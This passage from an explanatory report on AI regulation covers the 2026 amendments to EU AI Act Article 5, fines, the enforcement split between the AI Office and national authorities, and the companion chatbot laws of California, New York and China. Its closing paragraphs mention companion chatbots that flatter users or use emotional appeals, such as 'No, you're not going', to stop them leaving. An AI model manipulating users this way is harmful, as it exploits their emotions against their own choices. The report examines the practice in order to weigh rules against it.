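Lawmakers amended Article 5 in July 2026 but did not change the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a), as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The amendment added bans on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the spread of "nudification" apps as a reason for the new bans, which took effect on December 2, 2026.

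They are simpler to apply than the ban on manipulation. An authority has to show what an app generates and, if the app wasn't made for that purpose, that its safeguards were inadequate. It does not have to prove harm in each case or show that the image distorted anyone's decision.

A company that violates any part of Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the limit is the lower of the two, as Jarovsky (2026) explains for the new bans in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A companion app company with an annual turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €700,000.

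National authorities enforce most of the Act, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. But the July amendment gave the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for AI systems built by the company that made the underlying model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Office's responsibility also covers AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. These powers have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including AI for law enforcement and the courts.

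The AI Office would therefore normally oversee ChatGPT, while a national authority would oversee a small companion app that runs on another company's model. That could be a drawback, because the small app may be more manipulative than ChatGPT, and the national authority may know less about the underlying model than the AI Office does.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and that civil society groups were calling for full enforcement of the Act.

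### Rules on emotions, broadcasts and companions

Other laws avoid some of these difficulties by dropping the harm condition or requiring a notice. The simplest is EU broadcasting law, which prohibits subliminal techniques in commercial communications, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. An advertiser who flashed a message at viewers, as Vicary claimed to have done, could not defend himself under that law by showing that sales stayed flat, though this defense might succeed under the AI Act.

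The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition, Article 5(1)(f), covers reading emotions rather than changing them. It prohibits AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, organizations that use emotion recognition generally have to tell the people exposed to it. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, such as a face or voice, so an assistant that guesses a user's mood from typed words probably falls outside these rules.

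California and New York have laws specific to companion chatbots. New York's has applied since November 2025 and California's, known as SB 243, since January 2026. Both concentrate on suicide and on ensuring users know they are talking to a machine. An early version of the California bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting, but legislators removed that part. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules that went further by addressing emotional manipulation directly.

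| Rule | Technique or product | Disclosure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive AI | None required, but openness supports a defense | Distorted decision and significant harm |
| AI Act, emotion recognition | AI that infers emotions | Notice to people exposed; banned at work and in education, with exceptions | No proof of harm needed |
| EU broadcasting law | Subliminal techniques in commercial communications | A notice would not make them legal | No proof of harm needed |
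| California | Companion chatbots | Notice that the chatbot is artificial if users could be misled; reminders every three hours for known minors | Suicide and self-harm |
| New York | AI companions | Notice at the start and every three hours that it isn't human | Suicide and self-harm |
| China, 2025 draft | Humanlike AI, including emotional manipulation | Notice that it is AI; reminder to pause after two hours | Dependence, self-harm and damage to mental health |

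A notice that a chatbot isn't human helps people who have forgotten or never knew. It does little to counter flattery or emotional appeals to stay when a user says goodbye, because the people in those experiments generally knew they were talking to software. EU consumer law may be more useful because, as the European Commission notes, it covers misleading and aggressive business practices without requiring significant harm, though it protects people only as consumers.

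A rule in the Chinese draft fits the farewell messages best. It would require companion services to offer an easy way to exit and forbid them to obstruct users who want to leave. An authority could then object to a message such as "No, you're not going" without first proving harm to the user.
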